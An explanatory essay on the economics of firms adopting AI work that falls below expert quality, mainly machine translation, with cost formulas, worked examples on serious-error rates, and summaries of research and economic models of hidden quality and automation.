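# Why firms deploy AI that is cheaper but worse than experts

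## What it means for AI work to be good enough

Firms now use artificial intelligence (AI) for work they used to buy from translators, editors, illustrators and customer service agents. Although some of the AI's work is as good as theirs, firms also accept work that is worse than a competent professional would deliver, because they expect the savings to outweigh the damage. Whether this is sensible depends on what "good enough" means and on who is harmed if the firm has misjudged.

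A company that makes mountain bike suspension forks and wants to sell them in Spain needs its installation manual in Spanish. It can hire a translator who knows bikes, print an unedited machine translation, or pay someone to correct the machine's draft. The prices differ widely. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) puts the average cost of machine-translating a thousand short texts, roughly 20,000 words in all, at 20 cents. Corrected machine output costs about 60% as much as a traditional human translation, according to a 2023 estimate by Arle Lommel, an analyst at the market research firm CSA, quoted in Lee's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*. Prices have probably changed since then.

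Translators call correcting machine translation post-editing, and it comes in two grades. ISO (2017), the international standards body, defines full post-editing as work that produces a result comparable to a human translation. Light post-editing aims only at "a merely comprehensible text". The usual advice is to choose between full post-editing, light post-editing and no correction based on how readers will use the text. *Re-thinking Machine Translation Post-Editing Guidelines* assigns raw, uncorrected output to texts that people only browse for information. Venkatesan (2025), in *Revisiting Post-Editing for English-Chinese Machine Translation*, links light post-editing to an older practice of making minimal corrections to documents with "perishable information". The information in a fork manual is not perishable, since the owner may need it years later.

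ISO is now revising its standard. DIN (2026), the German standards body, opened a draft for comment in September 2026. The draft's title refers to "non-human translation output" instead of machine translation output. According to ATC, the British association of translation companies, the revision adds a clause and an annex to help project managers decide whether a text is suitable for post-editing.

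The company might knowingly accept the weaker Spanish because it may not need expert quality, the standard that a competent, experienced professional in the trade would meet. One translator told Lee about a friend who specialises in outdoor sports. A fork maker might hire someone like her because she knows what the parts are called. But perhaps a bike shop fits most of the forks, the diagrams convey most of the information, and no one has ever returned a fork over a clumsy sentence.

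The acceptance bar is the lowest quality that a buyer or manager will use without further work, and it can be well below expert quality. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea in its ratings of AI output, where work can be "minimally sufficient" to a hypothetical manager and still be worse than an average worker's.

The acceptance bar is the quality people will put up with, while the cost-adjusted bar is the quality at which the saving from using AI just covers the expected cost to the firm of the AI's extra errors. Suppose the company saves $2,000 on the manual, and a wrong instruction would cost it $100,000 in refunds and replacements. Using AI then saves money on average as long as it adds less than a one-in-fifty chance of such an instruction. The two bars can differ, because a manager who never hears about the errors may accept work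 that loses the firm money, and a fussy manager may reject work that would have saved it money. The cost-adjusted bar includes only the firm's own losses, so the loss to a rider whose fork comes loose counts only if it leads to a claim against the company or a lost sale.

A wrong tightening torque in the manual is a serious error, meaning one that causes real loss to the firm, the customer or a third party, while an awkward phrase is a blemish. Finding out which of these the Spanish text contains has a verification cost, the time and money needed to check whether output is right. If nobody at the company reads Spanish, it must hire someone who reads both languages to go through the text line by line. That person might as well fix the mistakes along the way, so a proper check costs nearly as much as post-editing. Skipping the check is cheaper, but then the company does not know whether the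 translation meets the cost-adjusted bar.

### Better than whom

People who disagree about whether AI is good enough are often comparing it with different alternatives: the best expert, the worker it would replace, or leaving the work undone.

AI translation is still worse than a careful expert's on hard material. Zouhar and colleagues collected 3,456 examples that contributors had written to make current systems fail, each with rules describing the mistake to look for. An example qualified only if all but two of up to ten systems broke a rule while the contributor's own translation passed. One example is an English sentence about two new nurses who share the men's 100-metre world record. Leading systems translated "nurses" with a feminine Czech noun, although the sentence makes it clear that the nurses are men. On the text-only test set, the best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied every rule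 in about 40% of cases, compared with about 99% for the human translations.

That gap overstates the difference on ordinary text, because the contributors looked for failures and the human translations were included only if they passed. Zouhar and colleagues therefore had 22 other bilingual people score a sample. They still scored the human translations higher, by 81 points to 77 before they saw the rules and by 91 to 68 afterwards.

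The worker an AI would replace is often not the expert it is measured against. Researchers who test translation systems commission human translations as model answers. At WMT, the annual machine translation conference, annotators mark errors in both these translations and the systems' output. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) re-examines these records. In 2022 and 2023, the human version ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, it ranked first in none of three, and for English to Spanish it came eighth of fifteen. Over the three years, annotators found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human segments, depending on the language pair. Many of those errors are small, and model answers for a research conference are not the same as commercial jobs. Still, a firm that compares AI with an ideal translator, but hires whoever is cheap and available, holds AI to a higher standard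 than it holds people.

Some of the work AI does would otherwise not be done at all. ISO lists among the benefits of machine translation that clients can have material translated that otherwise could not be. Lommel accepts that most buyers would choose a top translator if they could, but points out that without machine translation they would usually get an untranslated text. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, generalised the point in *The Best Available Human Standard*, a 2023 essay in One Useful Thing. He proposes comparing AI with the best person actually able to help in a given place and moment, and adds that for many people this person "is nobody". The fork maker might pay for Spanish and German translations but never for a Slovene one, so Slovene riders would have to choose between a machine-translated manual and an English one.

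This comparison is the most favourable to AI, but doing without is not always the worst outcome. Readers with no translation know they need to ask someone or study the diagrams, but readers who don't know their translation is wrong will follow it. *Errors in handling and manufacturing of orthopaedic implants* (Fakler, Robinson and colleagues, 2007) describes a German hospital where staff took the English label "non-modular cemented" to mean "without cement". Between May 2006 and March 2007, surgeons put knee implants into 47 patients without the cement that the parts required, and 30 of those patients had undergone a second operation by the time of the article. The mistranslation was one cause among several. The package contained an instruction in German, and Fakler and colleagues also blame the surgeons for not noticing the implant's coating and a manufacturer's representative who was present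 at the operations. Staff made the translation error without any AI, so relying on them instead of software does not guarantee a correct translation.

Firms go wrong when they apply the result of one comparison to a different one. A firm that would otherwise have no Slovene manual has good reason to print a machine translation, but this doesn't justify dropping its Spanish translator, because in Spanish the alternative is a human translation.

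### The same average, different errors

A high average score is compatible with very different rates of serious error. The European Parliament buys translations from outside contractors and marks samples of them out of 100. The Directorate-General for Translation's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) sets out the arithmetic. A minor error, which leaves the text usable and understandable, has a multiplier of 50. A major error, which impairs either, has 150. A critical error, which makes the text unfit for use, has 1,500. The evaluator adds up the penalties, divides by the number of characters in the sample, multiplies by 100 and subtracts the result from 100. (There are also weights for types of error, which the example below sets to one.)

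Suppose two systems translate manuals of 15,000 characters each. System A makes three minor errors in every manual, so each manual scores 99. System B translates nine out of ten manuals without error, scoring 100 on each, but makes one critical error in the tenth, which scores 90. Both systems average 99. After a thousand manuals, system A has made 3,000 minor errors but all its manuals are usable, while system B has produced a hundred manuals that nobody should follow.

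A buyer who reads a few samples will probably prefer system B. If a manager checks five of its manuals at random, there is a 59% chance of finding nothing wrong, whereas every manual from system A has visible faults. The Parliament's scheme is also strict about critical errors, counting each one as equal to thirty minor errors. The scoring rules in WMT (2026) have only two grades: a minor error, such as awkward phrasing, loses 2.5 points, and a major one that confuses or misrepresents the meaning loses 10, so four awkward phrases lose as many points as one false statement.

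Real documents show the same split. Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but not fail-safe*, ran 310 German radiology reports through the translation system DeepL and had eight radiologists grade the English. The mean grade was 3.73 out of 5, and 65% of the grades were "good" or "excellent". But in one report DeepL translated a German word for increased sclerosis, a hardening of tissue, as "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system, and in another it named the wrong joint. The radiologists agreed poorly on the grades but closely on which words to change, which suggests that the average grade was less reliable than the corrections.

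Software that could cheaply pick out the dangerous reports would help. Seibold and colleagues tested standard translation metrics and two language models as judges on the 30 reports that all eight radiologists had read, and no method reliably separated the reports that needed review from the rest. The test was small, but Zouhar and colleagues found something similar on their hard examples. They asked six language models for a general quality score, and all six rated Gemini's translations above the human ones, even though Gemini broke at least one rule more than half the time on these texts.

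Judging how serious a mistake is requires knowing what the text is for, so no list of mistakes can settle it in advance. Al Sharou and Specia (2022) give the examples of a wrong date for an appointment and a wrong number or currency in a contract, slips of a character or two that can be catastrophic for the user. Transius, a centre for legal translation studies at the University of Geneva, notes in its grading scheme that a punctuation error may be critical in a sensitive passage and have no significant effect elsewhere.

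### Translation, editing, illustration and customer service

A good translator uses knowledge that isn't in the source text. Barbara Leon, who translates legal documents, told Lee that ChatGPT would translate the legal term "trust" as *confianza*, the Spanish word for trusting someone. Leon chooses from 20 or 30 translations, depending on the law in both countries. The reader tends to be harmed first by this kind of mistake, but neither the buyer nor a reader who has only the translation can usually see it, because the sentence still reads fluently.

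Copy-editing a finished draft means correcting grammar, spelling and punctuation, keeping names and figures consistent, and raising queries with the author. Experience matters most for the queries, such as noticing that a date on page 90 contradicts one on page 12. An author can review the changes an editor or AI system made, but finding the errors they missed means editing the text again. Most missed errors only embarrass the author and the publisher, but a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose can hurt the reader.

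A commissioned illustrator works from a client's brief and usually sends sketches, revises them and delivers a picture that the client has permission to use. A good illustrator also interprets the text and can keep a character recognisable over forty pages. The buyer can see most defects at a glance, so checking the work takes little effort. The exceptions are technical errors, as in an exploded drawing of the fork, and problems with rights. In his essay, Mollick suggests using AI to make a start-up's logo but advises great care about copyright. The client takes on the copyright risk by publishing the image and cannot detect it by looking at the picture.

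In customer service, a good agent recognises when the standard answer does not fit the case and has the authority to do something about it. Customers notice when an AI system fails to help, but not always when it gives a wrong answer. If the customer gives up, the firm may not notice either failure. The customer loses time or money immediately, while the firm loses later if the customer leaves.

The usual safeguard is escalation, the transfer of a case from the AI system to a person. Gartner (2026), a business research firm, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, and 87% called it essential that companies using generative AI offer a way to reach a human agent. Gartner's analyst Eric Keller warned that customers who go through several failed AI exchanges before reaching a person are less likely to use the tool again. Escalation means paying wages that the system was supposed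 to save, and a firm can cut that cost by making the person harder to reach.

Customer service managers also report considerable deployment pressure, the push from costs, budgets and competitors to put a system into use before it reaches expert quality. When Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 service leaders in October 2025, 91% said their executives were pressing them to implement AI. In results published in April 2026, Gartner (2026) reported that 80% felt pressure to change their workforce and 31% had made or were planning AI-driven layoffs of frontline staff. Budgets also suggest this pressure. Among 199 leaders Gartner (2026) surveyed in spring 2026, spending on AI had risen by 38%, while overall service budgets had risen by 2%.

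None of these figures measures quality, and an executive who pushes for AI may be right that it works. But a manager who has been told to deploy it on a nearly flat budget has little reason to pay for a thorough check that would most likely delay deployment.

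## Models of when a firm chooses cheaper, weaker work

Economists and computer scientists have modelled the fork maker's choice in several ways. The simplest model works out what each method is expected to cost and picks the cheapest. A firm that orders many documents pays to produce and check every one, and a few of them go on to cause a serious error. If the firm spreads those losses over all the documents, each one costs:

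production cost + checking cost + (chance of a serious error × loss to the firm)

The chance is the residual error rate, the share of outputs that still contain a serious error after checking. The formula assumes that all the documents are equally useful if nothing goes wrong and that the firm can survive its losses. A small company that would go bankrupt from a single $50,000 claim should pay more to avoid errors than the formula implies.

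Suppose a translated document costs $150 from an expert, $60 as a post-edited machine translation and $1 as raw machine output, including any checking. Suppose also that serious errors remain in 1% of the expert's documents, 2% of the post-edited ones and 6% of the raw ones.

| Loss from one serious error | Raw | Post-edited | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | **$31** | $70 | $155 |
| $5,000 | $301 | **$160** | $200 |
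| $20,000 | $1,201 | $460 | **$350** |

Post-editing costs $59 more per document than raw output and removes four serious errors per hundred documents, so it pays for itself once an error costs the firm more than $59 ÷ 0.04 = $1,475. The expert costs another $90 per document and removes one more error per hundred, which is worth paying for only if an error costs more than $90 ÷ 0.01 = $9,000. Raw output is therefore a sensible choice for a firm that would lose $500 per error, but a firm that would lose $5,000 would do better with post-editing.

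These break-even points depend on differences between small error rates, which are hard to measure. If the true raw error rate were 3%, raw output would be cheapest up to $5,900. But if the true rate were 6%, a firm that checked 100 raw documents would still have about a one in seven chance of finding serious errors in three or fewer.

A poor illustration rarely causes a serious error and is more likely to reduce income. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), a model of creators on a content platform, fits this case better. In the model, AI work costs a fraction as much as human work and can be worse or better. If income rises in proportion to quality, a creator gains from using weaker AI work whenever the income lost is smaller than the cost saved. For instance, if an AI picture saves $450 on a product that would earn $5,000, it is worth using as long as it reduces that income by less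 than 9%.

### Putting a price on errors

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) proposes nearly the same formula for choosing between language models. It adds prices for waiting and for abstention, which means the system declines to answer and may pass the question to a person. The price of error is what the firm would pay to avoid one mistake.

One estimate of the price of an error in medical diagnosis is based on malpractice suits. A suit costs about $500,000, and the estimate assumes one suit per 100,000 diagnoses. Two-thirds of suits follow a genuine error, and about one diagnosis in a hundred is wrong. Roughly one error in 1,500 therefore leads to a suit, so the price is $333 per error. This counts only lawsuits and leaves out any losses to the other 1,499 misdiagnosed patients.

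Zellinger and Thomson tested six models on hard mathematics questions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cost 10 to 100 times as much per question but made far fewer mistakes. They were the more economical choice once a mistake cost more than 20 cents (the figure in the paper's abstract is one cent). Zellinger and Thomson conclude that firms automating meaningful work should usually choose the most powerful model available, because running it costs very little compared with errors.

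This is good advice for choosing between models, where prices differ by a few cents, but it doesn't settle the choice between a model and a person, where the difference in the invented example is $149. With a gap that large, the same formula that ranks an expensive model above a cheap one can rank the cheap model above the expert.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), the proprietary AI model with the lowest expected cost was neither the lowest-priced nor the most accurate. The researchers could correct errors by running each step several times, so a mistake required only a few more runs. A firm that learns of its mistakes from customers can't correct them this way.

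Some firms cannot put a price on an error but are willing to set a limit on the error rate. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) models a system in which AI drafts an answer and an automatic verifier scores it. If the score is high enough, the system releases the answer. Otherwise the AI tries again, and after a set number of failed attempts the case goes to a person. The firm aims to automate as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate among released answers below its limit. Lowering the pass mark or allowing more attempts can automate more cases, but it may raise or lower the error rate, so the firm has to measure it.

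A manager who sets a limit on the error rate implicitly puts a price on errors, even if they pick the limit because it sounds strict and never calculate that price. In the invented example, a firm with a 2% limit would choose post-editing, which is the cheapest method only if an error costs between $1,475 and $9,000. Zellinger and Thomson make the general point that, under certain mathematical conditions, every price of error corresponds to some limit on the error rate and vice versa.

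According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), firms that rely on benchmark averages will also adopt AI too often because of the inspection paradox. Someone who reaches a bus stop at a random time is more likely to arrive during a long gap between buses than a short one, so the average wait is longer than the timetable suggests. Similarly, a worker's tasks are more likely to fall into the wide gaps in an AI system's competence than the narrow ones. If the gaps are random, a typical task falls into a gap twice as wide as the average. A firm can therefore adopt a system with good average scores that leaves its workers worse off if they trust it blindly.

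### When the worker decides how much to check

The firm bears the losses from errors, but a worker often decides how carefully to look for them. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or pass on the AI's output unchecked. Checking takes effort, and a worker who finds an error has to redo the task.

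In this model, the worker's payoff changes in proportion to the share of tasks they delegate, so they almost always do best by delegating either none or all of them. A small improvement in the AI, or a small difference in how well someone checks its output, can cause a sudden switch between manual work, AI with checking and AI without checking.

The numbers used to illustrate the model show how the worker and the firm can disagree. The AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A failure instead of a success costs the worker 14 units and the firm 26. Passing on unchecked AI output therefore costs the worker 1.4 units in extra failures, which is a good trade if doing the task by hand takes more effort than that. The same decision costs the firm 2.6 units, and it gets back at most 1.5 from the effort saved. Here the worker is being rational and has the right beliefs about the AI, so training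 them to be less trusting would not help. (People also miss errors when they do check, which this model allows for.)

A firm that uses the adoption formula should enter the error rate that results from the checking its staff actually do. If it enters the rate from a careful pilot, and staff later approve everything because that is easier, the firm will have chosen the wrong method.

### Why the last few points of accuracy are expensive

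The models so far treat the AI's quality as fixed, but firms can also pay for better AI. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that chooses how accurate to make its system. A more accurate system leaves less work for people but costs more to build, and the cost rises steeply as accuracy gets close to perfect. The firm keeps improving the system until the next improvement would cost more than the wages it saves, and people do the remaining work.

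To estimate the costs, Li and colleagues trained image classifiers in 80 configurations, varying the amount of data, the size of the model and the number of categories. They converted accuracy into working time by drawing on psychologists' finding that people take longer to choose when there is more uncertainty to resolve. They assumed that if the AI removes 80% of a worker's uncertainty about the right category, it saves 80% of the worker's time.

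When a task involves choosing between two categories, a small system replaces about 80% of the labour. A system with four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times the size replaces 91%. With 500 categories, the same expansion raises the share from 35% to 75%. The extra spending is much more useful on the harder task because the small system leaves much more labour to replace.

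Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 tasks in the US economy that computer vision could partly do, such as inspecting baggage. In late 2023, they used the online platform Prolific to recruit 3,778 people familiar with the occupations, whom they describe as domain experts, and asked them how often employees doing each task make mistakes. They used the answers to set the accuracy that the finished work had to reach, so the standard is a typical worker's reported error rate, which may be well short of expert quality.

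If every firm builds its own system, automation is worthwhile for about 11% of these visual tasks, measured by pay. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points and full automation for 2.4. For the rest, the wages saved would not cover development costs. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small.

Sharing the systems reverses this result. If all the firms in a narrowly defined industry group use the same system, the share worth automating rises to 96.7%. If the whole economy uses the same system, it reaches 99.6%, of which 95.8 points are full automation. Even then, the savings come to less than 4% of all US labour compensation, because most work isn't visual classification.

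Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this when each firm develops its own AI, but not when firms share it. Translation and customer service look closer to the shared case, since a few suppliers sell the same language models to everyone. But a firm still has to connect a shared model to its records and adapt it to its customers, and Li and colleagues treat economy-wide sharing as an upper bound. Partial automation may well last in these trades, but the cost of building accurate AI is a weaker reason to expect it there than in a firm that trains its own inspection system.

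### If accepted quality stays the same

In that model, people always bring the AI's work up to the required standard, so the customer never gets anything worse. Esposito and Zhang (2026) also hold quality equal in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, where AI work corrected by people and work done by hand "deliver the same accepted output". A firm uses AI for a task when computing and the wages for review and correction together cost less than the wage for doing the task by hand.

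Suppose a task takes a person an hour, at $40, and reviewing and correcting the AI's version takes 15 minutes, or $10. The firm will use AI if computing, including failed attempts, costs less than $30. If review takes the full hour, AI is not worth using even if computing is free. For most short texts, computing costs only a few cents, so almost all the cost of using AI is the reviewer's time.

If quality is held equal, the expected loss from errors is the same for both methods, so the last term of the adoption formula cancels out. This assumption is reasonable if the firm enforces a fixed standard. But a firm can also save money by reviewing less and letting more errors through. An economist who applied this model to data on the firm's hours, but had no data on its errors, would mistake the reduction in hours for an improvement in the AI.

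In Esposito and Zhang's model, AI reduces the hours that existing products need but also makes more new products worth starting, and these take time to develop before they employ many people. They simulate a 50% improvement in the efficiency of AI computing, together with a fall in the effort needed to start a project. If existing products are slow to expand and the improvement arrives all at once, hired hours drop by 4.6% immediately and recover after about three years. If the improvement is spread over seven years, hours never fall by more than about a quarter of a percent. The long-run result depends on how much people cut their working hours as they get richer. If this effect is stronger, hours are still about half a percent below the starting path 15 years after a sudden improvement.

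### Small savings and so-so technologies

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo separate two effects of automation on the demand for workers. The displacement effect is the loss of tasks that people used to do. The productivity effect comes from doing those tasks more cheaply, which raises output and the demand for labour in other tasks. Technology can also have a reinstatement effect, which is the creation of new tasks for people. A so-so technology is one that displaces workers but raises productivity only a little.

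In the invented example, if an error costs the firm $1,400, raw output has an expected cost of $85 and post-editing $88, so the firm drops the post-editor and saves $3. If an error costs only $100, the expected costs are $7 and $62, and the firm saves $55. The post-editor loses the same $60 job in both cases. If post-editing made up a tenth of the firm's costs, the first switch would reduce total costs by about 0.3% and the second by about 9%.

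Any technology is so-so for a firm that barely finds it worth adopting, because the saving at the break-even point is zero. Widespread adoption is therefore poor evidence of large gains. Fortune (2026) reported a similar view from Acemoglu, that marginal improvements and integration costs can keep gains small even when automation is widespread.

The displacement can still be large. In *Tasks At Work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) compared 500 groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016. When automation replaced workers in 10% of a group's tasks, the group's wages fell by 12% and its hours worked per person by 8.2%, relative to other groups. These figures cover older technologies. Because they are relative, they do not show whether automation made workers as a whole poorer.

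MIT Sloan, a business school, gives self-checkout kiosks and automated phone service as examples of so-so technologies. Acemoglu told the school that such technologies are "not really improving productivity or reducing costs", and cited Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant as an example. The plant suffered delays and malfunctions, and Elon Musk later called the decision a mistake. This use of the term is looser than the definition, because a firm that adopts a so-so technology need not be making a mistake. It may correctly expect to save a little money.

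The term also does not mean low quality. Raw output has six times as many serious errors as the expert's work, but with a $100 loss per error, its expected cost is $7 instead of $151. The firm gains, and so do its customers if it passes the saving on and bears the cost of its own errors. Where the alternative is no translation, using raw output displaces nobody. For example, a company that values a Slovene manual at $40 would not pay $60 for a post-edited one, but it gains $33 from a raw translation after allowing for errors.

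In a related objection, *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that deepening automation can have a huge effect on growth and that Acemoglu dismisses this effect without good reason. Deepening automation is his term for using AI to improve tasks that machines already do, which raises output without taking more tasks from people. Translation has many examples, such as a website that already published raw machine translations ten years ago, where a better system improves the text without displacing anyone.

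Whether cheaper, weaker work is a real gain or a so-so one therefore depends on how much of the saving is left after paying for errors, checking and integration. Machine translation is so cheap that errors have to be fairly expensive, or checking fairly thorough, before most of the saving disappears. Customer service seems more likely to produce so-so results, because a failed conversation often leads to another call and a person has to handle the case anyway.

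### Who can still sell expert work

Once rivals adopt AI, prices change too. Suppose a translation agency sells post-edited documents for $60 and finds that many customers would accept raw output. It can keep most of the difference until another agency offers raw output for less. Competition then pushes the price of raw output towards $1, and customers get the saving. An agency that hasn't switched loses the customers who care mostly about price. It may have to offer raw output to keep them, even though it will earn very little from it.

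Some firms can still sell better, more expensive versions. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) analyses a market in which buyers differ in how much they would pay for better quality. With free entry and competition, each level of quality sells for what it costs to produce. Buyers move up to better versions as long as the improvement is worth more to them than the extra cost. An expert who charges $150 can stay in business if enough buyers think the better work is worth the extra money.

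In the invented example, buyers value quality because it prevents losses. A buyer who would lose $5,000 from an error can get post-editing at an expected cost of $160. The expert's errors would cost the same buyer $50 on average, so this buyer would pay the expert at most $110. The limit is $260 for a buyer who would lose $20,000 and $26 for one who would lose $500. If experts cannot work for less than $150, they keep only the buyers who would lose more than $9,000 from an error.

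Mussa and Rosen assume that the cost of producing each quality is constant, so in their model the price of expert work stays at $150 and fewer people buy it. In practice, translators who have trained for years and have no better offer may accept $110 for a while, which would win back the buyers with $5,000 at stake. Buyers with $20,000 at stake would pay up to $260, but an expert can charge that much only if no equally good expert charges less.

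AI can take customers from experts without matching their quality. If better AI drafts reduced the error rate of post-edited work from 2% to 1.5% at the same price, the expert would be worth hiring only when an error costs more than $18,000, up from $9,000.

A fall in the price of the lowest-quality option can hurt people who are cheaper but less accurate than experts more than it hurts the experts. *Nonconvex Production Technology and Price Discrimination* (Jing and Radner, 2004) extends Mussa and Rosen's model to a firm with several production methods, and shows that the firm will not offer a middling quality if it costs too much compared with the qualities on either side. The same arithmetic applies to buyers in the invented example. No buyer would pay more than $30.50 for a translator who makes serious errors in 4% of documents, a rate halfway between those of raw and post-edited output,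 because above that price either raw output or post-editing is a better deal. No buyer would choose post-editing if it cost more than about $120.

The tiers also affect each other's quality. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform that sells both human work and AI content trained on that work. The AI improves with the number of creators who contribute and the quality of their work. As the title indicates, paying creators for their data can increase displacement, so it doesn't necessarily remedy lost sales. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) summarises an argument by Yuan and colleagues that platforms should charge for using generative AI, because mass adoption by low-quality creators would otherwise drive out high-quality ones.

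Mussa and Rosen show that a monopolist will usually make its cheaper versions worse than they would be under competition, so that demanding customers do not settle for them. Suppose casual customers would pay $5 for an extra point of quality and demanding ones would pay $20. If the seller makes its basic version one point worse, it has to cut the basic price by $5. Demanding customers value the lost point at $20, so even at the lower price the basic version is $15 less attractive to them, and the seller can raise the premium price by that amount.

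In Mussa and Rosen's model, lower quality is also cheaper to produce, so a small reduction in quality costs the seller almost nothing. But a worse AI translation may cost just as much to produce as a good one. In that case, the seller in this example would profit from deliberately making the translation worse only if there were more than one demanding customer for every three casual ones. An agency that sold both AI and expert translations and had no serious rivals could therefore have a reason to keep its AI version worse than necessary, but competition would remove that reason.

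All these predictions about prices assume that buyers know the quality of what they are buying. If a fork maker cannot read Spanish, an expert who charges $150 for a translation has to persuade it that the work is better than a $1 translation that looks the same.

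## Models of why a firm's quality bar can be too low for others

The adoption formula counts only the firm's own losses. Suppose a serious error in the fork manual costs the company $500 in refunds and costs readers $5,000 in damage and medical bills. With the same prices and error rates as before, each document costs:

| | Raw | Post-edited | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the firm | **$31** | $70 | $155 |
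| Readers' losses | $300 | $100 | $50 |
| Total | $331 | **$170** | $205 |

The firm chooses raw output because it saves $39 compared with post-editing. Readers lose an extra $200, so the firm and its readers together are $161 worse off. The firm's cost-adjusted bar is too low, but the right bar is still below expert quality, because hiring the expert instead of a post-editor would cost another $90 and prevent only $55 of losses.

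The firm would make the right choice even if it paid for only about a fifth of the harm to readers. Post-editing becomes its cheapest method once an error costs it $1,475, which would happen if it bore $975 of the $5,000 that an error costs readers.

If riders knew the error rates, they would together pay up to $200 more for forks that came with the post-edited manual, which costs only $59 more to produce, so nobody would have to make the firm pay. Economists have several explanations for why this bargain may not happen.

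### Buyers who cannot see quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how hidden quality can destroy a market. Sellers of used cars know whether their car is good, but buyers don't, so every car sells for the same price. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. If buyers offer $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on sale is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. The same problem arises at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though every sale could have benefited both sides.

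The same thing can happen with translation. Suppose a fork maker that can't read Spanish would pay $200 for an expert translation and $40 for raw AI output, and some sellers pass raw output off as expert work. If 80% of sellers are honest, a translation from a random seller is worth $168 on average. At that price, an honest seller who pays an expert $150 makes $18, while a dishonest one who spends $1 on raw output makes $167, which attracts more dishonest sellers. Once fewer than about 69% of sellers are honest, buyers will no longer pay enough to cover the expert's $150, and the experts leave.

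Akerlof assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. But a company that publishes a translation nobody has checked knows little more about its quality than readers do, so it has little to disclose.

Buyers can sometimes pay for an inspection. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, proposes that inspection is worthwhile only if:

ability to tell good work from bad × difference in value ≥ cost of inspection

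Ability runs from 0 to 1, and the condition assumes a fixed mix of good and bad work. In the example, the difference in value is $160, so an inspection with an ability of 0.9 is worth up to $144. If AI drafts become so fluent that ability drops to 0.25, the inspection is worth at most $40.

Cao argues that better AI makes the problem worse because careful human work becomes harder to pick out. But if AI output looks better because it is better, the difference in value between it and careful human work also shrinks, and buyers lose little by not inspecting. They lose more if AI output becomes convincing faster than it becomes correct. Cao worries mainly that people will stop spending years learning a skill if buyers won't pay extra for it, which could happen even if buyers are getting good work.

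Cao's examples show how much the stakes affect whether people check citations. A field report on 300 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR 2026 found fabricated citations in at least 50 of them, which three to five reviewers per paper had missed. Reviewers could look up every reference in a single paper, but they receive too many papers to do this for all of them. Lawyers do check AI-written briefs, because courts punish those who file invented citations.

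### Reputation, guarantees and labels

Akerlof lists institutions that counteract the effects of hidden quality, including guarantees, brand names, chains and licences. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again, but this deters poor quality only if the seller has enough future profit to lose.

Suppose an agency sells post-edited translations and each customer stays until the first serious error. An agency that does the editing keeps a customer for 50 documents on average. One that secretly delivers raw machine output saves $59 per document but keeps the customer for only about 17. Honesty pays only if the honest agency makes at least $29.50 profit per document, which means charging about $90 for work that costs $60. If competition pushes the price down to $60, an agency makes more money by skipping the editing.

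If the customer needs only ten documents, the profit would have to be more than $300 per document, because a dishonest agency has a better than even chance of completing all ten without a serious error. Repeat purchases therefore protect a company that orders translations every week better than they protect a rider who buys a fork every few years.

A guarantee can work without repeat business. If the agency promises to pay $1,500 for each serious error, secretly delivering raw output saves it $59 but adds $60 in expected payouts. The agency must have the money, though, and the customer must be able to prove that the translation caused the loss.

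Another option is to label AI systems with information about their quality. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of decisions that they could make themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Participants who had no information about the systems used AI too little when few systems were poor and too much when many were. Seeing each system's accuracy, even without the quality of its data, helped participants enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems.

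With full information, participants avoided the poor systems but still delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They lost about 20% compared with delegating everything. Buyers can therefore set their own bar too high, and better labels may not fix this.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports experiments on markets, such as car repair, where the expert knows which service the customer needs and the customer doesn't. Language models acting as experts earned much more than human experts did, at the customers' expense. But when human experts could use a language model and customers could see the model's objective, the market worked better than one with human experts alone.

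### One quality for every customer

Customers can get too little quality even when they know exactly what they are buying. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1975 that a firm with market power chooses quality to suit its marginal customers, the ones who are close to not buying. The total benefit depends on how much all its customers value quality, so quality can be too low when the other customers value it more than the marginal ones do.

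Suppose a broadband company has 1,000 customers, who would each pay up to $40 a month if AI handled customer service. If human agents handled it, 800 customers would pay up to $50 and the other 200 would pay only up to $41. Human agents would add $4 per customer to the company's other costs of $10 per customer.

With AI, the company charges $40 and earns $30,000 a month. With human agents, it earns $27,000 if it charges $41 and keeps every customer, or $28,800 if it charges $50 and loses the 200. It therefore uses AI. But human service is worth $8.20 more to the average customer and costs $4 more to provide, so the company and its customers together would be $4,200 a month better off with human agents.

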